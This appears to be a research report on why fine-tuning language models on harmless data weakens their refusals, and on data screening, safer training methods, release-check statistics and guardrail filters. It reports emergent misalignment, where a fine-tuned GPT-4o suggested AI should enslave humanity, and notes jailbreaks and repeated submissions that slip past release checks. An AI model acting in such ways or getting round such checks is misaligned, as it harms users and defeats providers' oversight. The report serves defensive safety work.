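**Similarity between harmless and harmful examples.** Training on a harmless question changes the weights to make the model more likely to answer it. The same change affects other inputs that the model represents in a similar way. If some of those are harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to answer them too, and nothing in the customer's data trains it to refuse them.

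The audio results fit this account well. Kimi-Audio's rate was 87.1% with the quarter of the questions closest to harmful requests and 3.3% with the most distant quarter. But similarity cannot be the whole explanation. When Guo and colleagues used a related measure to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should have done the least harm, the harmful-response rate still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A second selection method gave a rate of 66.7%.

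Fine-tuning may also weaken safeguards more when the data resembles the developer's safety training data, as *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* proposes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this similarity among the things that can override safety training. However, *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) compared three popular instruction datasets with a public safety dataset and found that ORCA was the most similar, yet models trained on it answered almost no harmful requests. All three similarities were extremely low, so this result is weak evidence against the proposal.

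**Learning to stop refusing.** Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, suggest looking at how the original model responds to the training questions. If it wrongly refuses a harmless question and the training file supplies a helpful answer, fine-tuning teaches it to answer instead of refusing, and this can carry over to harmful requests. They found that data constructed from such examples weakened refusals substantially, while ordinary benign data weakened them modestly by comparison.

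What a model learned from harmless questions it had originally refused did not always carry over to harmful requests. In one comparison, the original model refused two sets of harmless training questions about equally often (91% and 94%). After training on the first set, it did not refuse 69% of harmful requests, compared with 5% after training on the second, apparently because the model could learn a narrow rule that applied only to the second set's questions. The 69% and 5% figures each come from a single training run, but the gap between them is very large.

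This matters for customers with a good reason to reduce refusals, such as the maker of a history tutor that won't discuss gunpowder. The obvious remedy is to train the tutor on questions it has wrongly refused, but those examples are the most likely to teach it to stop refusing in general. Even with harmless data and a sensible purpose, the customer would still need to check whether the tutor now answers questions about making gunpowder at home.

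### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also cause bad behaviour that has little to do with the training task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a hosted commercial model, to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humanity, and some of its other advice was violent.

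The researchers found the effect in several models, including the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. How the behaviour spreads from one task to another is still unclear.

According to a referee's report in the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the effect did not appear when users in the training data had explicitly asked for insecure code. A cybersecurity teacher might make such a request for a class exercise, and the model would then be doing what the user wanted. The same answer can therefore affect a model differently depending on the question before it, which makes it harder for a provider to screen training files.

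Insecure code is not benign data, so this experiment doesn't show what happens to a careful customer. It is still relevant to well-meaning customers, because a software company might fine-tune a model on its own old code without knowing that some of it is insecure. A scan for violence, hate or sexual content would probably not flag that code. However, a few accidental flaws may not have the same effect as a dataset full of them.

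Emergent misalignment also exposes a gap in the usual safety tests. Nearly all the experiments described above measure how a model responds to harmful requests, but GPT-4o gave its worst answers to harmless questions. A release check made up only of harmful requests could miss such answers.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) found a similar effect in Gemma3-4B, a small open model that accepts images. They trained it on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it about unrelated pictures and topics. An AI judge scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100, with higher scores being worse. The fine-tuned model averaged 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text-only questions, while the original model scored 1.4 on the image questions.

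With a lighter form of LoRA, the model scored 39.1 on images and 1.2 on text. A provider that tested it only with text might have approved it. The gap between images and text appeared at every LoRA size the researchers tried. The paper gives the same image score of 39.1, with the same margin of error, for a separate experiment in which 10% of the training data were harmful, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

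The best comparison for harmless image data is still a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct raised the share of its answers with the top harm score from 0% to 18.8%.

### Hosted commercial models

These experiments used two hosted models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on ordinary benign data. None of the studies included GPT-4.1-mini, the tutor company's model. OpenAI and Microsoft now also block fine-tuned models that fail a release check, so a model as damaged as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo of 2023 might not reach the public today.

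The open-model results are directly relevant to services such as Foundry that let customers tune Llama, Qwen or Ministral. They are weaker evidence about large closed models, whose developers may use other methods to train them to refuse. In the Qwen3 family, the highest harmful-response rates after LoRA tuning were 33.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 35.8% for the 14-billion and 21.9% for the 32-billion. Three models are too few to predict the rate for a much larger one.

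OpenAI's release check already produces results for each category of harm, and publishing the averages would reveal more about commercial services than another study of small open models.

### How much training settings matter

Kim and colleagues dispute the idea that fine-tuning on benign data inevitably harms safety. They argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss. In its simplest form, one training step changes the weights θ as follows:

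$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

Here *B* is the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each step), *gᵢ* is the gradient for example *i*, which gives the direction of the correction, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A high learning rate moves the weights a long way in each step. A small batch makes the direction more erratic because the direction depends on only a few examples. Trainers can also combine several batches before each step, which has much the same effect as using a larger batch.

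Qi and colleagues had already noticed that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safeguards more. Kim and colleagues searched for better training settings. With Llama-2 and the Dolly dataset, they cut the harmful-response rate from 16% to 4.6%, and the model's score for following ordinary instructions rose slightly. With Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but quality dropped slightly. Better settings also reduced the rate for two other small open models trained on Dolly, from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49% to 18.3% for Phi-3.

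The researchers explain this with the idea of a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which the model still refuses harmful requests. To test how easily a model leaves it, they added random noise to Llama-2's weights. As the noise increased, refusals disappeared while the quality of ordinary answers declined only slowly. Large training steps could have a similar effect.

The results from Guo and colleagues partly support the case for gentler training. The table compares training all the weights against using LoRA, both on random Alpaca examples. The general knowledge figures are scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would earn about 25%.

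| Model and method | Harmful-response rate: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | General knowledge: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
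| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

The training that produced the worst safety results also damaged the models in other ways. After all its weights were trained on 5,000 examples, Llama did little better than guessing on MMLU, so few customers would deploy it. The LoRA version of Llama is more worrying because it fulfilled 44.8% of harmful requests but kept nearly all its general knowledge, so it would look like a success to the customer.

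LoRA alone is therefore not enough to preserve safeguards. The experiments by Cao and colleagues support this, since most of their weakened models had been fine-tuned with LoRA. Following official advice also failed to prevent harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Alpaca with the officially recommended learning rate and batch size, 16.1% of its answers received the top harm score.

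Better settings also helped less against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. The tuned Llama-2 in the study by Kim and colleagues answered 57.5% of these with the original settings and 48.9% with the improved ones. Its success on difficult but harmless prompts fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, so some of the gain in safety came from making the model less useful. The researchers also chose the best settings after trying many, so the improvement may be larger than a customer would get on a new dataset.

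The right settings vary between models. Kim and colleagues tried learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005 for Llama-2, but between 0.00000002 and 0.000002 for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. To find a good value, a customer would need many training runs and a safety test after each one. The provider could do this search once for each base model and make the result the default for every customer, although customers with unusual data might still need a different value.

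The training method could be another default. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards preserves safeguards. This method rewards a model for correct answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation. It could suit training the tutor to solve algebra problems, but a program can't easily check whether an explanation was kind or clear to a struggling pupil.

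Providers already control many of these choices. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI let them change only one training setting, the number of passes through the data, and the model still stopped refusing many harmful requests. It is not known whether OpenAI considered safety when it chose the other settings. A provider that wants its default settings to preserve refusals has to test whether they do, on the kinds of data its customers use.

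## Experiments on data screening, safer training and release checks

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, a provider can screen the training data, change the training method and test the result. The best-supported change to training, and one of the simplest, is adding a few safety examples to the customer's data, which often sharply reduces harmful answers with little downside. Screens for harmful content do little about harmless data that makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Newer screens that predict each example's effect on the model do better, but researchers have tested them mostly on open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. None of these measures reliably restores a model's original level of safety, so the provider still needs to test the model before release, and a small test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

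### Screening for harmful content

A provider can screen training data with a classifier. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, takes a question and its answer and estimates the probability that the pair is unsafe. The provider can then remove every example that scores above a cut-off, or reject the whole file.

Classifiers vary a lot even on openly harmful data. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) reports that, on a dataset of only harmful examples, IBM's Granite Guardian missed 3% and Llama Guard missed 18%. The researchers then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the examples each classifier had let through. The model's harmful-response rate was 21% with Granite Guardian, 44% with Llama Guard and 97% with no filter.

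Even a classifier that made no mistakes would miss much of the problem, because it rates an example's content and not the effect of training on it. *DataShield* ranked the instructions and answers in Dolly by Llama Guard's scores and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 examples rated safest. The model then fulfilled 67% of harmful requests, compared with 37% after training on 1,000 random examples and 13% before any fine-tuning.

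*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that screening is also not enough to stop determined misuse. Better screening is still worthwhile for the many customers who mean no harm.

### Scoring examples by their effect

Several methods from 2026 try to predict what each example will do to the model. *DataShield* starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal. It averages the model's internal state over the compliant answers and over the refusals, and takes the difference as a "compliance direction", *v*. Each training example then gets the score

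$$s = (h_{\text{file}} - h_{\text{model}})\cdot v$$

where *h* with the label "file" is the model's average internal state for the answer in the customer's file, and *h* with the label "model" is its state for the answer it would have given by itself. A high score means that the example pulls the model towards complying.

The high-scoring examples in Dolly were mostly brainstorming and open questions with long answers. One answered a request for views on parenting with a wistful passage about hugs and lost tempers. Low-scoring examples mostly involved sorting items into categories or finding a fact in a given passage. If the same holds for school lessons, the tutor company's long, friendly explanations would be riskier than its true-or-false quizzes.

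The researchers took 10,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, removed the riskiest 20% and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses to one set of direct harmful requests.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | After, with all the data | After, without the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
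| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Filtering helped every time, but only Llama-3-8B with Alpaca came close to its original rate. The smaller dataset explains little of the improvement, because an older scoring method that also removed 20% of the Alpaca examples left Llama-3.1-8B at 58.3%. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), so computing time is not a serious obstacle. *DataShield* does not report how well the filtered models did their intended jobs, which is the main gap. A customer that loses a fifth of its data, mostly open-ended answers, may lose much of what it wanted the model to learn.

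*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* looks at changes to the weights instead of internal states. Its method works out the update that a single example would cause, then compares it with two reference directions. One leads from the original weights to a version trained on harmful answers, and the other to a version with extra safety training. The score is

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left(u_m(z)\cdot d_m - u_m(z)\cdot s_m\right)$$

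where *u* is the update from example *z* to weight matrix *m*, *d* is the harmful direction and *s* the safe one, all scaled to length 1. Without that scaling, examples with short answers get misleadingly high scores.

To test the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, from riskiest to safest. The harmful-response rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The rates fell steadily in 10 of 12 tests across three models. Scores calculated on the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the groups correctly for a 32-billion-parameter model, where the rates ran from 29% down to 2%. A provider could therefore score the data on a small, cheap model, if the ranking also holds for much larger commercial ones.

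Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, showed that this kind of scoring can handle very large datasets. They compared the updates from all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, with the updates from known unsafe answers. They finished in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs by calculating updates for only the last four blocks of a small model. Most of the researchers work at DatologyAI, which curates training data.

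They then removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. An automated jailbreak succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B 47.7% of the time after training on all the data and 37% after training on the filtered data. When an AI judge chose which 20% to remove by reading the content, the rate was 47.3%, almost the same as with no filter. The other two models showed similar improvements, and scores on knowledge, coding and mathematics mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. These rates measure resistance to a strong attack, so they are weak evidence of how the models respond to a pupil's plain question.

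The filter removed arithmetic word problems more often than algebra with explicit steps. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of complying immediately, but they stress that they have not shown this. If they are right, a tutoring company's word problems would be riskier to fine-tune on than its equations.

The same method partly detected the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Given an insecure example and a closely matched secure one, it ranked the insecure example as riskier 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Guessing would score 50%. The comparison used harmful answers from models that the insecure code had already misaligned, so a provider could use the method to trace a problem after a failed test, but less easily as an early warning.

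### Filtering only after a failed test

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the model before removing any data, because removing a fifth of every customer's data would be wasteful if most jobs are safe. The service fine-tunes the model on the whole file and runs a safety check. If the model passes, the customer gets it unchanged. If it fails, the service scores each example by whether training on it would make the model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" than with "I", the usual first word of a refusal. The service then removes the worst examples and trains again from the original model. It also checks that the new model still does the customer's task, adjusts the cut-off for removal if necessary, and rejects the job after a set number of failed attempts.

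Scoring takes about as much compute as one pass through the data. If a three-pass job failed its check, the provider would run three passes for the first attempt, the equivalent of one for scoring, and nearly three for the second attempt, or about seven in total instead of three. If one job in ten failed and the second attempt always worked, the provider's average training compute would rise by only about 13%, not counting the tests.

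Hu and colleagues report that harmful-response rates stayed below 6% with little loss of task performance. But they built their test datasets by mixing ordinary data with harmful examples, so the results are weaker evidence of how the approach handles files in which every example is harmless. The approach also depends on an accurate safety check, because a damaged model that passes by mistake gets no filtering.

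### Adding safety examples

The simplest way to change the training is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's file. The model then learns from both kinds of data, and training tries to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + \rho\, L_{\text{safety}}$$

where each *L* is the ordinary training loss on one kind of data and ρ sets how much weight safety gets.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Gemma-3-4B to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The customer's file had 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful. Adding 100 safety examples cut the harmful-response rate from 34.9% to 3.1%, while accuracy on the reviews fell only from 94.4% to 94.2%. If the added examples are about as long as the customer's, training costs about 10% more. The method was much less effective when 25% of the file was harmful. The harmful-response rate was then 37.5%,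 compared with 53.8% for plain fine-tuning, but few well-meaning customers would upload a file like that.

Choosing safety examples carefully protects slightly better than choosing them at random. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 500 random safety examples reduced the harmful-response rate from an estimated 58% to 8.7%, while examples chosen to cover many kinds of harm and focus on clear refusals reduced it to 7.8%.

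*DataRx* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on harmless school mathematics and found that a small number of well-chosen safety examples greatly reduced harmful answers. As the share of safety data grew, however, the models generally refused innocent questions more often. In some cases they also became more harmful again, possibly because the added examples covered too few kinds of risk. For the history tutor, too much safety data could bring back the refusals its maker wanted to remove.

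*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found a similar trade-off in safety training done before the customer's fine-tuning. With a larger share of safety examples, refusals survived later fine-tuning better, but the quality of ordinary answers gradually fell. Every training mix had 1,000 safety examples, so raising their share from 10% to 80% meant cutting the ordinary examples from 9,000 to 250. This shortage of ordinary data may explain some of the loss in quality.

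### Removing conflicting updates

Yi and colleagues developed SafeGrad for files in which the customer's data and the safety examples pull the weights in opposite directions. At each training step it calculates a gradient for the customer's examples and another for the safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it changes the customer's gradient to

$$g'_{\text{customer}} = g_{\text{customer}} - \frac{g_{\text{customer}}\cdot g_{\text{safety}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safety}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safety}}$$

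Suppose a model had only two weights, with a customer gradient of (3, −2) and a safety gradient of (0, 1). Their dot product is −2, so the formula adds 2 × (0, 1) and the customer's gradient becomes (3, 0). The customer's data still change the first weight but no longer push the second away from safety. Finally, SafeGrad adds the safety gradient multiplied by ρ.

When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, SafeGrad cut the harmful-response rate on the film-review task from 54.1% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.5%. Adding safety examples in the ordinary way left the harmful-response rate at 32.7%. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much computing as plain fine-tuning, measured by GPU memory multiplied by time, partly because it runs a copy of the original model for comparison. A version without that copy used twice as much computing as plain fine-tuning and had a harmful-response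 rate of 11.7%. About 20 trusted safety examples were enough for the full version.

The paper's most important result for honest customers may be its measurement of how often the gradients conflict. On a scale where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the customer's and safety gradients scored −0.16 when all the customer's data were harmful and 0.02 when none were. With clean data, the formula would therefore seldom have much to remove, and most of SafeGrad's benefit would have to come from the safety gradient it adds at every step. Mixing in safety examples does something very similar and costs much less.

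### Weighting parts of a response

A training example can be good in one part and dangerous in another. A nutrition lesson might give three paragraphs of sound advice and then recommend a week without food. An ordinary filter has to keep or discard the whole lesson. *Shape it Up!* introduces a method called STAR-DSS, which runs a safety classifier on the answer as it grows, a few words at a time, and uses the results to weight the training:

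$$L = \sum_t \left[v_t\, L_{\text{copy},t} + (1-v_t)\,\lambda\, L_{\text{stay},t}\right]$$

Here *v* is the classifier's probability that the answer is safe up to that point. The "copy" loss is the usual training loss for token *t*. The "stay" loss penalises the tuned model for moving away from the original model's predictions, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The model would learn the good nutrition advice normally but learn little of the advice to fast.

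On a completely harmful dataset, the small Llama model's harmful-response rate was 11% with STAR-DSS, 21% with filtering and 97% with plain fine-tuning. The general-knowledge score did not fall (47.3% against 47.2%). A second test, closer to an ordinary customer's situation, used nine parts mathematics problems to one part harmful examples and one part safety examples. The harmful-response rate was 2.5% with STAR-DSS, 5.8% with filtering and 10.5% with simple mixing. Accuracy on the mathematics was between 35.0% and 35.6% for all three.

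STAR-DSS is also less sensitive than filtering to the choice of classifier. Switching to one that missed more harmful examples raised the harmful-response rate by 23 percentage points with filtering but by only 4 with STAR-DSS.

STAR-DSS would do almost nothing, though, for a customer whose harmless training data was weakening the model's refusals. When the classifier rates every part of an answer as safe, *v* is close to 1 and the method is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers found that *v* stayed near 1 throughout the answers in a set of school mathematics problems.

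### Why published results are hard to compare

Each of these methods did well in its inventors' experiments. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them under the same conditions, alongside a new method, also called Surgery. The new method penalises parts of the model that focus more heavily on a single token when processing harmful answers than when processing refusals. Lisa, an older method, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, and limits how far the weights can move. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after training on 1,000 examples, either all mathematics problems or 90% mathematics and 10% harmful data.

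| Training method | Harmful-response rate, clean data | Mathematics accuracy, clean data | Harmful-response rate, 10% harmful data | Mathematics accuracy, 10% harmful data | Hours | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.1% | 67.2% | 27.6% | 64.7% | 0.19 | 97 |
| Lisa | 11.3% | 69.4% | 14.8% | 69.5% | 0.42 | 148 |
| SafeGrad | 13.1% | 62.5% | 18.5% | 65.3% | 1.47 | 129 |
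| STAR-DSS | 13.5% | 59.8% | 16.8% | 57.1% | 0.27 | 122 |
| Surgery | 5.5% | 69.4% | 8.9% | 68.5% | 0.24 | 102 |

On clean data, SafeGrad and STAR-DSS reduced harmful answers by at most two percentage points and lowered the customer's accuracy by five to seven points. SafeGrad also took nearly eight times as long as plain fine-tuning. Surgery looks much better, but that may be partly because researchers usually know how to get the best from their own method. Surgery also needs both a set of harmful answers and a set of refusals.

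SafeGrad's results vary widely between studies. On film reviews with Llama-3-8B, Yi and colleagues reported an average harmful-response rate of 2.9%, while Liu and colleagues reported 16.1%. Yi and colleagues trained with LoRA and averaged over files with 5% to 25% harmful data. Liu and colleagues trained all the weights, used 10% harmful data and judged the answers with a different classifier. Both figures may be correct, but a provider that chose a method by comparing figures from different papers could easily choose badly.

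Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 recent methods for preserving safeguards and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that nobody else used. They built a toolkit, SafeTuneBed, to make such tests more consistent.

In their own trial of the toolkit, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on harmless data with plain LoRA failed to refuse between 12% and 25% of harmful requests, depending on the task. With Lisa, it failed to refuse as many as 39%. Lisa did better with Alpaca and 30% harmful data, where the failure rate was 18.6%, compared with 38.5% for plain LoRA. A provider that turned Lisa on for everyone by default because it resists heavily poisoned data might therefore make honest customers' models less safe. However, Liu and colleagues found that Lisa helped slightly on clean data, so whether it helps or harms there seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

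Protection can also reduce performance on the customer's tasks. *RefusalGuard* (2026) restricts how fine-tuning can change a model's internal states. This method preserved far more refusals than plain LoRA after training on harmful data, but plain LoRA still performed best on the tasks themselves.

### What a release check can prove

Suppose a provider sends a tuned model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If its true harmful-response rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

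$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or just under 5%. Higher rates would make it less likely still, so the provider can take 1% as a 95% upper bound. With *n* requests and no failures, the bound is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests with no failures. With three failures in 300 requests, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%.

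The calculation assumes that each request is drawn independently and at random from the kinds of harmful request that matter. If the 300 requests are 10 questions, each worded 30 ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a question, the test contains only 10 independent results. The bound is then about 26%.

The provider also needs an accurate judge of the answers. If the judge misses 18% of harmful answers, the share that Llama Guard missed in the harmful dataset above, the 1% bound rises to about 1.2%. This correction is small, but it could be much larger for answers in a language the judge handles poorly.

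Dividing the requests among several categories weakens what the provider can conclude about each one. Spread over 13 categories, the number in OpenAI's published check, 300 requests leave about 23 per category. A clean result in one category then gives an upper bound of about 12% on its failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1% in every category would take about 3,900 requests in total. A category with no requests gets no bound, however well the model does in the others. A check without ordinary questions also cannot detect emergent misalignment.

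The provider also has to decide how many failures to allow. A rule of no failures in 300 tests would pass a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% about 22% of the time, and would block one with a rate of 0.1% about 26% of the time. Some models would almost never pass, even before fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B, for example, fulfilled 12.8% of the harmful requests in the *DataShield* test without any fine-tuning. A provider of such a model would be applying a rule to its customers that its own model fails.

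### Comparing with the original model and retesting

Running the same requests on the original and the tuned model shows what fine-tuning changed. Suppose the original fulfils 9 of 300 harmful requests and the tuned model fulfils 18, including 12 that the original refused. The tuned model also refuses 3 that the original fulfilled. If fine-tuning had made no real difference, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 12 or more being for the worse would be less than 2%. The provider can therefore be fairly confident that the model has become less safe, even though it still refuses 282 of the 300 requests.

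The provider needs an absolute limit on how often the tuned model fulfils harmful requests, as well as a rule that it must be no worse than the original. Under the second rule alone, if the original already fulfils a quarter of harmful requests, the tuned model could do the same and pass. The provider should also compare every version with the developer's original, because a customer may fine-tune its own earlier version repeatedly. If each version were compared only with the previous one and allowed a rise of two percentage points, five rounds could add ten points without any version failing.

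A passing result applies only to the version the provider tested. When Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, the harmful-response rate after fine-tuning on the partly harmful data rose from 27.6% to 43.2% with plain fine-tuning and from 8.9% to 23.3% with Surgery. Mathematics accuracy fell below 10% in both cases, so a customer would surely have noticed a problem. Smaller changes can go unnoticed, so new data, new settings or a new base model should each trigger another test.

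Repeated attempts also make a release check easier to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 requests without a failure. If a customer trained ten such models and submitted each one, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. If the provider uses the same requests every time, the customer or an automatic filter may end up fitting the model to them. The provider could keep a separate set of requests for the final test and demand a larger sample after each failure.

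### Which methods are ready to be defaults

Adding safety examples is ready for wide use on hosted services. It costs little and works with existing training software, and several research groups have found that it helps. Providers should start with a small share of safety examples and test for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. They should also let customers with special needs, such as the maker of a violence classifier, ask for a different mix.

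A platform that hosts another company's model may not have the data that the developer used for safety training. Public collections of refusals can fill part of the gap, and *GR-SAP* (2026) describes a way to have the model produce safety examples. A classifier checks the model's answers to harmful questions, and the method replaces unsafe answers with refusals before adding them to the training data. The paper reports that training on these difficult cases can make a model safer than it was originally. Microsoft could use this approach for Qwen or Llama without asking their developers for anything.

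A release check that compares the tuned model with the original is also ready to use. It doesn't require access to the weights or depend on why refusals weaken, so it works for both small open models and large commercial ones. Based on the statistics above, a provider needs a few thousand automated requests per model to get a meaningful result in every category.

Effect-based scoring is better suited to explaining a failed check than to removing data from every job. The scores would let a provider show the customer which examples probably caused the failure. The customer could then rewrite its most valuable examples instead of losing them. Silent removal by default would be premature until researchers have measured how it affects customers' own tasks.

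SafeGrad, STAR-DSS and Surgery are not ready to be defaults. The evidence for them comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of it concerns files that contain harmful data. SafeGrad and Surgery require safety data that the provider must own or obtain, and STAR-DSS requires a good classifier. STAR-DSS may still suit customers whose files, such as crisis helpline transcripts, are likely to contain some harmful passages.

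Providers could answer many of the remaining questions by running experiments on their customers' fine-tuning jobs. With customers' agreement, a service that trains 2,000 models a month could add safety examples to a random half of the training files and compare the release-check results. If 100 of the 1,000 models trained without the added examples failed, and 50 of the 1,000 trained with them did, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

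## Tests of guardrail tools on running models

Unlike a release check, which samples a model's behaviour before launch, a guardrail checks requests and answers while the model is in use. It can keep blocking harmful requests even after the model has stopped refusing them. But products vary widely, and in tests from 2025 and 2026, one filter blocked nearly all the harmful requests in one study and almost none in another. Harmful requests are also rare, so most of what even a good filter blocks may be harmless.

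### How a guardrail works

Suppose a pupil asks the AI tutor how to go a week without eating. Before the model answers, an input check scores the question in each category it covers, such as violence or self-harm, and compares each score with a threshold. If the self-harm score is too high, the system can block the question, log it and let it through, or escalate it to a member of staff. An output check then does the same with the model's answer. Output checks are essential for catching emergent misalignment, because the harmful answer can follow a question that looks innocent.

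Guardrail products use different scoring scales. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety gives a whole number from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor a whole number from 0 to 3, and OpenAI's moderation model a number between 0 and 1. A customer who changes product therefore has to choose new thresholds.

A classifier's score may look like a probability without being one. If 0.8 were a true probability, about 80% of the texts with that score would be harmful. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no clear evidence that scores from classifiers such as Llama Guard can be read this way. The safest way to choose a threshold is to test several on human-labelled examples from the customer's own product.

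### Classifiers, rule frameworks and cloud products

Open classifiers are models that anyone can download and run. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and checks both text and images, according to Hugging Face (2025). Some classifiers come with a built-in list of harms. Others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, apply a policy that the customer writes into the prompt, as *Iris Content Guard* (2026) explains. A school's policy could allow questions about the history of gunpowder but block recipes for it.

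A rule framework coordinates the checks and determines what happens next. NeMo Guardrails, an open library from NVIDIA, can run a classifier as one of several steps. The tutor company could use a framework like this to show a pupil the school counsellor's number whenever the self-harm score passed a threshold. How well the framework works depends on the quality of its rules and the classifiers it calls.

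Cloud products such as Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails save customers from running a classifier themselves. Bedrock customers can set filter thresholds, name topics to avoid and remove personal information, according to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*. Customers still have to know which topics and thresholds to choose.

### How much harmful content filters catch

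Kang and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, testing 19 filters in eight fields. They collected more than 150 real policies, used AI models to write examples that broke the rules, and paired these with safe examples on the same topics. The table shows the share of rule-breaking examples that seven of the filters detected.

| Filter | Messaging on social media | Finance | Education | Cybersecurity |
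|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 81.6% | 86.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85.1% | 77.1% | 65.2% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 54.8% | 60.6% | 23.1% | 75.9% |
| Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | 27.9% | 53.0% | 43.9% | 79.7% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation model | 14.7% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 46.9% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 12.7% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
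| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 2.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 40.0% |

Microsoft's product scored low partly because its four categories don't cover some of the education examples, such as cheating and breaches of pupils' privacy. But that doesn't fully explain why it caught so little on social media, where its categories are more relevant. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, which sells guardrails, although its product was not among the 19 tested.

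Other tests give very different results for the same filters. ShieldGemma 2B, at the bottom of this table, blocked 1,044 of 1,100 dangerous medical requests in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026). *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models, likewise found that the ShieldGemma family caught a large share of unsafe content but also raised many false alarms. But Kang and colleagues found that filters generally erred towards letting harmful content through. Customers can't assume that a filter is strict or lenient without testing it on their own kind of traffic.

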